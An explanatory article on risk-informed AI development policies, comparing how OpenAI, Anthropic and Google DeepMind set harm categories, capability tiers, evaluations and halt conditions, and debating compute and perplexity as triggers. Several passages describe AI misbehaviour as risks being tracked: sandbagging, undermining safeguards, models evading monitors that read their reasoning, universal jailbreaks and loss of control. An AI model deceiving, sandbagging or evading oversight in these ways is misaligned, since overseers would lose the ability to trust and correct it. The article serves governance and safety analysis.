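# Risk-informed development policies for AI: how they are built and how they differ from voluntary safety commitments

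## What a risk-informed development policy is

A risk-informed development policy is a written set of rules that sets what an AI developer may do with a model according to how dangerous the model is. The developer tests the model and places it in a risk tier (a band of assessed danger with a fixed set of duties). It must meet that tier's duties before it trains the model further, uses it inside the company or releases it. The developer can release a low-tier model with ordinary precautions, but it must add protections before going ahead with a high-tier model. At the top of the scale, it may have to stop work.

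The rule on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It has two tiers, High and Critical, and adds no requirements for models below High. A model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft to a set standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before any outside release. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that tier.

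### Where the phrase comes from

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to track and guard against catastrophic risks from its models in four areas: individualized persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt on their own. One of the team's jobs was to write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" (RDP). OpenAI promised that the RDP would cover the testing and monitoring of capabilities, protective actions, and a governance structure to oversee the process.

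OpenAI used the name "risk-informed development policy" only briefly. Its update for the UK AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023, described much the same document under the title Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), and the first version, a "Beta" dated 18 December, kept that title (OpenAI, 2023). The earlier name is still a good label for the whole class of policies because it describes the mechanism and isn't part of any company's brand.

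A rival name, "responsible scaling policy", was already in use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such policies that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted the term for its own policy. "Scaling" here means making models more capable by training them with more computing power. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive attributed the rapid progress of AI to the growth in available computation, which he put at eightfold each year. OpenAI deliberately avoided the word "scaling". It explained that capability can rise dramatically without much more scale, for instance through better algorithms, and that it wanted a policy that would govern a more capable model whatever the source of the improvement.

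This view had gained support by April 2025, when OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than the earlier approach had needed. Even so, the two names describe more similar ideas than they suggest. METR also framed its limits in terms of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has since acknowledged drawing on METR's proposal.

The choice matters most when a developer is deciding when to test. A developer that tracked only the size of its training runs would miss a model that became more dangerous in some other way. OpenAI's rule requires it to assess any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold it has not yet dealt with. That can include a model already on the market, if the company decides to let customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) or to release its weights (the numbers that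 make up the trained model).

### What such a policy has to contain

These policies apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI's 2023 announcement used the term for models that would exceed any then in existence, while the British government's definition, which appears in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), also included models that match the best of the day. Under either definition, the category changes as models improve, and a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Some laws instead use a cut-off based on the amount of computing power, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on one.

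Within that scope, a policy needs a list of harms, tiers, tests, duties for each tier, a decision-maker and a rule for changes. Most of this was already in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press notice of 27 October 2023 on what it called "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, companies would set out ahead of time which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. Setting these levels ahead of time is important because a developer that sets them after seeing the test results can always put them just above those results.

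If a harm is not on a policy's list, no result, however bad, will trigger a duty under that policy. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Persuasion was one of the four areas in the 2023 announcement, but in 2025 OpenAI moved it to other policies because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm.

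Each tier starts at a capability threshold, a description of something a model can do. The developer checks whether a model has reached it by running a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. An early example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. OpenAI reported that expert testers put questions relevant to weapons of mass destruction to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, then compared how long the research took. They found that using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough on its own to let someone acquire such weapons, but that it made obscure public information easier to find and understand. In a separate test, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, found early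 versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources unaided.

Testing alone does not make a policy risk-informed. OpenAI ran these tests before it had a Preparedness Framework, so it had published no tiers that set in advance how a worse result would affect the release.

The duties in a tier are mostly safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model with a given capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who gets access. The model can still do the dangerous thing in principle. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk, and the decision to release the model depends on whether that risk is low enough.

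OpenAI has handled this last step in two ways. Under the December 2023 version, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. It could deploy only models that scored medium or below, and it would stop developing a model whose risk it could not bring below critical. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", which had played no part in its work. It now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is probably closer to how such decisions are made, but it leaves more to the judgment of the people who make them.

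At OpenAI those people are all insiders. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Earlier, a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft approved the release of models above a certain capability, but it did not decide whether to train them. The Preparedness Framework extended the rules to cover development as well as release.

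A policy also needs a rule for how it can be changed. If a company can quietly rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it, the policy does little to constrain the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies, lists an update protocol among their shared features, along with accountability and conditions for halting development.

### Pledges, company frameworks and legal frameworks

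Three kinds of document are easy to confuse because the same companies write or sign all of them, and they use much of the same vocabulary.

General pledges are public promises about safety practice. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers made several at the White House, including pledges to test models before release and protect model weights. In May 2024, a larger group made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

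A company safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks. Examples include the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the policy that accompanied Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025).

Legally required frameworks are newer than voluntary ones. OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act.

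| Kind of document | Examples | Do duties depend on assessed risk? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pledge | White House commitments (2023), Seoul commitments (2024) | Not in the White House pledges; the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks | No |
| Company safety framework | Policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Usually | Not on the strength of the document alone |
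| Legally required framework | Frontier Governance Framework of OpenAI | Yes, in this example | Yes, the authorities that the law names |

OpenAI has a legal framework alongside its own Preparedness Framework, and the two differ. The legal framework sets a far lower threshold for harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework. However, its upper tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework where its practices exceed legal requirements. Anthropic similarly uses separate documents to address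 legal requirements that differ from its own policy or go further.

The last two columns of the table are independent. OpenAI's 2023 policy was risk-informed, with four risk levels and a consequence for the worst ones, but it was also voluntary, because no law obliged the company to write or follow it. The British government had asked developers for their safety policies, but it noted that its own suggested processes were not "government policy that must be enacted". Conversely, a law could require the same report on every model regardless of its risk, and that requirement would be enforceable without being risk-informed.

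A company can loosen a commitment it adopted voluntarily. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same. In the version of its policy in use in 2026, Anthropic gave up that approach, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. Its reason was that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI reserves a more limited right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

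### From the 2023 pledges to the laws of 2026

METR expected from the start that voluntary policies would lead to binding ones. In September 2023, it argued that voluntary policies could come quickly and would serve as a testbed for later regulation based on evaluations. That is roughly what happened in less than three years.

The White House pledges of July 2023 came first. Before the Bletchley Park summit that November, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine areas in which ministers had asked companies to explain their practices, starting with responsible capability scaling. Seven companies supplied policies, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (Beta) in December.

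At Seoul in May 2024, the signatories pledged to publish safety frameworks, which only a few companies had done before. In February 2025, Meta presented its framework as fulfilling that pledge. The same month, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed its Preparedness Framework as progress on the pledges the company had made at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI issued the framework's second version in April. By the end of the year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had assessed twelve such frameworks and noted that lawmakers had begun to base reporting requirements on them.

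California's Act took effect in January 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, one that combines safeguards in training and deployment. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed a model in the Critical tier for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

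## Choosing the harms and drawing the risk tiers

OpenAI could place a model in the Critical tier in September 2026 because it had defined that tier in April 2025. Writing such a definition takes four steps. The developer chooses which harms to cover, works out how someone would cause each one, decides how much damage counts as severe, and describes the abilities that put a model in each tier. Critics mostly argue about the last step, but the earlier steps determine much of its result.

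### Choosing the harms

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing for it and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can trace a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the framework's severity line.
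4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Measurability is the awkward criterion, since a danger can be just as serious when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some dangers that do not qualify as tracked categories into "research categories", which have no capability thresholds. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test), self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The research categories still have some effect. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for any model that reaches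 High or Critical in a tracked category.

A harm that a company cannot fully study may be left out of some of its risk tiers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, has a set of tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but the upper two mention only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to get anyway. The framework also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but describes no tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for that risk than testing beforehand.

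Unlike OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical tier through its hacking ability without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

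### Describing how the harm would happen

A threat model describes an attacker, the attacker's resources, the steps they would take to cause a harm, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier.

Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, an AI model significantly helps attackers with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. In the second, the attackers are a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. They lack one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide them to a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. An AI model crosses this second threshold if it can do that specialist's job.

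OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how much help a model gives against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer instead compared each model only with the one before it, each might add too little help to cross the threshold, even as the total grew.

The threat model also determines which protections make sense. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for models with dangerous biological capabilities did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. Someone who thinks a single stolen copy in the wrong hands is dangerous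 enough would reject this threat model, and therefore the security standard based on it.

Some threat models have no human attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic is right to list this separately, because evidence against every listed scenario does not address one that nobody thought of.

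### Setting the severity line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths, while its Frontier Governance Framework sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet only the second threshold. Anthropic gives no figure in its policy, but refers to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

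OpenAI's much lower severity line did not come with lower capability thresholds, and the upper tiers in the two documents are nearly identical. Keeping the thresholds is defensible for biological weapons. The skill needed to make a pathogen that kills 50 people may not be very different from the skill needed to kill thousands, since the size of an outbreak depends largely on what happens after release. The choice is harder to defend for cyberattacks, because attackers could plausibly cause a $1 billion loss with known methods, and a model that helps with known methods can stay in the lowest tier.

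### OpenAI's three tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework defines its tiers for cyberattacks and for CBRN threats as follows.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | CBRN threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's help is no better than public resources, or it gives material technical help with attacks that use known methods. | The model offers little advantage over public information and search engines, or gives minor help or makes things easier for experts. |
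| 2 | The model gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks. For example, it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. |
| 3 | With tools, the model finds and exploits zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. Alternatively, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Alternatively, with tools and equipment, it completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. |

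A zero-day flaw is one that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to High and Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In that framework, a High capability significantly increases an existing risk, for example by making ordinary cyberattacks more frequent, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

Tier 1, the lowest tier, is wide enough to include models that can help with real crimes. OpenAI's examples for it include generic questions about attack methods, but also coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign last longer.

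OpenAI has also drafted tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It calls most of these tiers exploratory. A Tier 1 model completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow tests that push it to. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. Because these definitions combine competence with stealth, it is unclear which tier would apply to a highly competent model that is bad at avoiding detection.

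### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw their lines

Anthropic used to have numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023, a level referred to both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. From October 2024, it referred only to the safeguards. According to the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, current models then needed ASL-2 safeguards, and models with higher-risk capabilities, such as help with weapons or autonomous research, needed ASL-3.

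Version 3 keeps the ASL names for protections already in use, but it has no numbered levels for future models. Anthropic had found that specifying a list of controls in advance was "overly rigid". Instead, a table matches each of the four thresholds with Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations mostly call for a strong argument from the developer. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should be able to argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

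Anthropic's standard of strong argument is more flexible, but Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. OpenAI's tiers have a similar weakness when OpenAI must judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Even so, a reader can check a model against OpenAI's description of Critical more easily than against Anthropic's standard.

The two companies can be compared most directly on automated AI research, where both have used numbers. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms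 each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. These gains multiply from year to year, so a doubled pace means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year.

OpenAI's Critical tier for self-improvement also has two alternatives, either a superhuman research agent or a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company whose research had doubled in speed could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still be far from the speed OpenAI specifies. Crossing OpenAI's threshold has the heavier consequence, though, because the Critical tier requires a halt on development.

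OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement is much lower. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July 2026, and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July version, Anthropic clarified that AI must speed up overall progress, and that merely offsetting a slowdown elsewhere does not count.

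The threshold caused further difficulty that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because one is about the company and the other about a single model, but a scheme that sorts models into tiers has no obvious place for a finding about a company's future.

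Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research, plus exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control. Most areas of misuse have only one level, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer to an estimate of risk than OpenAI's, but DeepMind does not say how much additional expected harm is too much.

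### Compute and perplexity as triggers

A capability threshold works only for harms that the developer has thought of. A policy can avoid this limitation by using a general measure of how powerful a model is.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the simplest such measure. A developer knows it in advance and can count it without running any test. The Frontier Governance Framework relies on legal compute thresholds to decide which models it covers. But compute doesn't capture the gains from better algorithms, which is why OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" in 2023. Anthropic's 2024 policy used compute only to help decide when to test a model, and the test then determined the duties. The policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements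 to a trained model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

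Pachocki reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

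He therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One candidate milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

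Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from METR who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from these efficiency gains.

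However, these scores are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. In an invented example, two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, and one that divides it into 120 scores 0.75. On Pachocki's scale, that gap looks like the difference between GPT-4 and a model doing groundbreaking mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this if the companies also used the same text.

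Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with his company's own loss curve and three objections. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

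Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

These objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, since he also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan favours several measures too, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Perplexity seems most useful as a signal that a model is different enough to need a fresh search for dangers, which is how Anthropic's 2024 policy used compute. It cannot replace a threat model, because nobody can tell from a score of 0.70 which safeguard to build.

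### Working back from a risk tolerance

A policy can also use estimated risk as its trigger. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept, and works out what capability would push the probability above that limit. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that people attempt 20 attacks of a certain kind each year, and that the developer will accept no more than 0.001 additional successful attacks a year because of its model. This is one every thousand years on average. If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by Δp, the rule is:

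20 × Δp ≤ 0.001, so Δp ≤ 0.001 / 20 = 0.00005.

The model may add at most one success in every 20,000 attempts. A small improvement at one stage of an attack can use up this allowance. For example, if attackers without the model have a 10% chance of completing the first of three stages, 5% the second and 20% the third, their overall chance is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. If the model raises the chance at the second stage from 5% to 5.25%, the overall chance rises to 0.00105, which uses the whole allowance.

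If safeguards stop 99% of attackers from getting any help, the model can be 100 times as helpful to the remaining 1% for the same risk, so the permitted rise becomes 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005. These two thresholds give the developer three tiers. A model that adds less than 0.00005 per attempt needs no special safeguards, and one that adds between 0.00005 and 0.005 needs safeguards that stop 99% of attackers. Above 0.005, the developer must find better safeguards or withhold the model.

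| Attempts a year | Tolerance (added successes a year) | Attackers stopped by safeguards | Permitted rise per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | None | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.001 | None | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.001 | None | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.01 | None | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.005 |

All the inputs are uncertain. Attackers hide, so the number of attempts is a guess, and the model may increase that number. If ten more people a year tried because of the model, and each still had the original 0.001 chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise by 0.01 a year, which is ten times the tolerance.

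The rise in the success rate is even harder to establish. To detect a change from 0.001 to 0.00105 in a controlled trial, researchers would need roughly six million people in each group by the usual statistical standards, and such a trial would also raise ethical problems. Developers have to use easier tasks as stand-ins and judge how the results carry over to real attacks.

The figure for safeguards can also change suddenly. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, safeguards that had stopped 99% of attackers may stop hardly any.

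The tolerance is a value judgment and can't be determined by experiment. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, an annual tolerance of 0.001 means accepting ten expected deaths a year, mostly among people who had no say in the decision. The tolerance also applies to only one developer, so five developers with the same rule would together accept five times the risk.

### Hidden tolerances and high thresholds

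Companies understandably prefer to describe capabilities when the inputs are this weak, but a capability threshold still implies a tolerance, even if the company never states it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, makes this point about OpenAI's High tier for biological and chemical weapons, which leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or 100% of them.

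In the invented example, we can assume that all 20 attackers are novices who would fail without the model. If the model enables 0.01% of them to succeed, it adds 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, already twice the tolerance. If it enables all of them, it adds 20, which is 10,000 times as many. OpenAI's wording is consistent with both readings.

Companies can reply that a made-up probability would be worse than an honest description. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, let alone put a number on the danger. The objection has some merit, because a precise figure can make a guess look more reliable than it is. But OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it already estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. It accepts a model if the residual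 risk is within "acceptable levels", but it does not define those levels numerically. A company that makes such estimates could publish the range it considers acceptable. Even a range that spans a factor of 100 would be far narrower than the gap between the two readings of "novice".

AI Lab Watch also objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks "sounds extremely high". The first of the two ways to meet it requires a model to develop working exploits of all severity levels in many critical, well-defended systems, with no human intervention. A model that needed an occasional hint from a skilled hacker could miss the threshold and still be very dangerous. The High tier has a similar gap because it requires a model to automate attacks, and AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates them.

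OpenAI judged that Astra had met the Critical threshold less than 17 months after defining it, which answers the part of this objection that says the threshold was out of reach. The threshold may still have been too high, because a model can do harm before reaching it. OpenAI's better defence is that the High threshold already requires safeguards before release. If Critical is too high, the gap is mainly in the limits on what the company may do with a model during development. Even during development, OpenAI slowed its training and tightened security in August 2026 on preliminary evidence about Astra, before reaching a firm conclusion.

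Lowering the top threshold would not fully solve the problem either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic has argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A lower threshold with the same heavy duties would create that incentive sooner. More steps with lighter duties would probably work better. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that for automated research, it may be worth adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the main one, with less demanding requirements.

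## Testing a model against the tiers

Once a developer has defined its tiers, it has to work out which one a model belongs in. Developers usually run cheap automated tests on every new model first, then ask experts to look more closely where the results are worrying, and leave the final decision to senior staff. The main difficulty is that a score only reflects what the testers managed to get out of a model, and an attacker might get more.

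### When to test

Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent some dangers. A thief could steal a dangerous model while it is still in training, and a model used only inside the company can do damage without reaching a customer. OpenAI therefore applies its Preparedness Framework to major new AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) even if only its own staff will use them. If its forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI also tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

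A developer can't test a model before training it, so it has to forecast from earlier or smaller models. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 set out when or how often to test. Microsoft screens a model during and after its first stage of training, and again before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months, because fine-tuning and better tools can strengthen an existing model. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release, and assesses later versions that have meaningful new abilities.

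Anthropic publishes its main assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

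Developers can save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had the same rating. Such comparisons are reasonable, but they carry over any mistake in the earlier assessment. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. It had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

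### From screening to a decision

OpenAI screens models with automated tests it calls "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI picks beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a tier. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies, tests by an outside organisation, or specialists trying to draw out harmful behaviour.

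In 2025 the group reviewed o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI launched under this version of the framework, and OpenAI reported that neither reached High in any category. The results for Astra were less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, gives these scores on the four screening tests for the High biological tier.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
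|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on human performance. For three of the tests, it used the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts, and for the 60-question test, it used the experts' consensus score. After OpenAI accounted for refusals, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. As a precaution, the company treated the model as High, and it said that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

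Screening tests of this kind give better evidence that a model falls below a tier than that it belongs there. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help when the laboratory work went wrong. If a model can't give that help, it is unlikely to enable the novice to succeed, so a low score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score shows only that the model can answer written questions. The novice might still fail to follow the advice at the bench or to obtain the materials. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a good score does not establish that it has. Stronger evidence would come from a test closer to the real task, such as a study that compares people doing harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

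The tests for the Critical biological tier are even less direct. OpenAI asked Astra to make four kinds of prediction, such as how changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra's best score on the protein task was 0.40, against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and it also fell short on the other three. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the protein threshold but still called the task difficult. The tests might miss other ways a model could help an expert, and a model could pass them without being able to design a pathogen.

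The final decision is therefore a judgment. OpenAI takes into account how sound each test was, and Anthropic does not fix the deciding tests in advance. This flexibility helps when a test is faulty, but it also reduces the benefit of setting thresholds early, because a company can usually find a flaw in a test whose result it dislikes.

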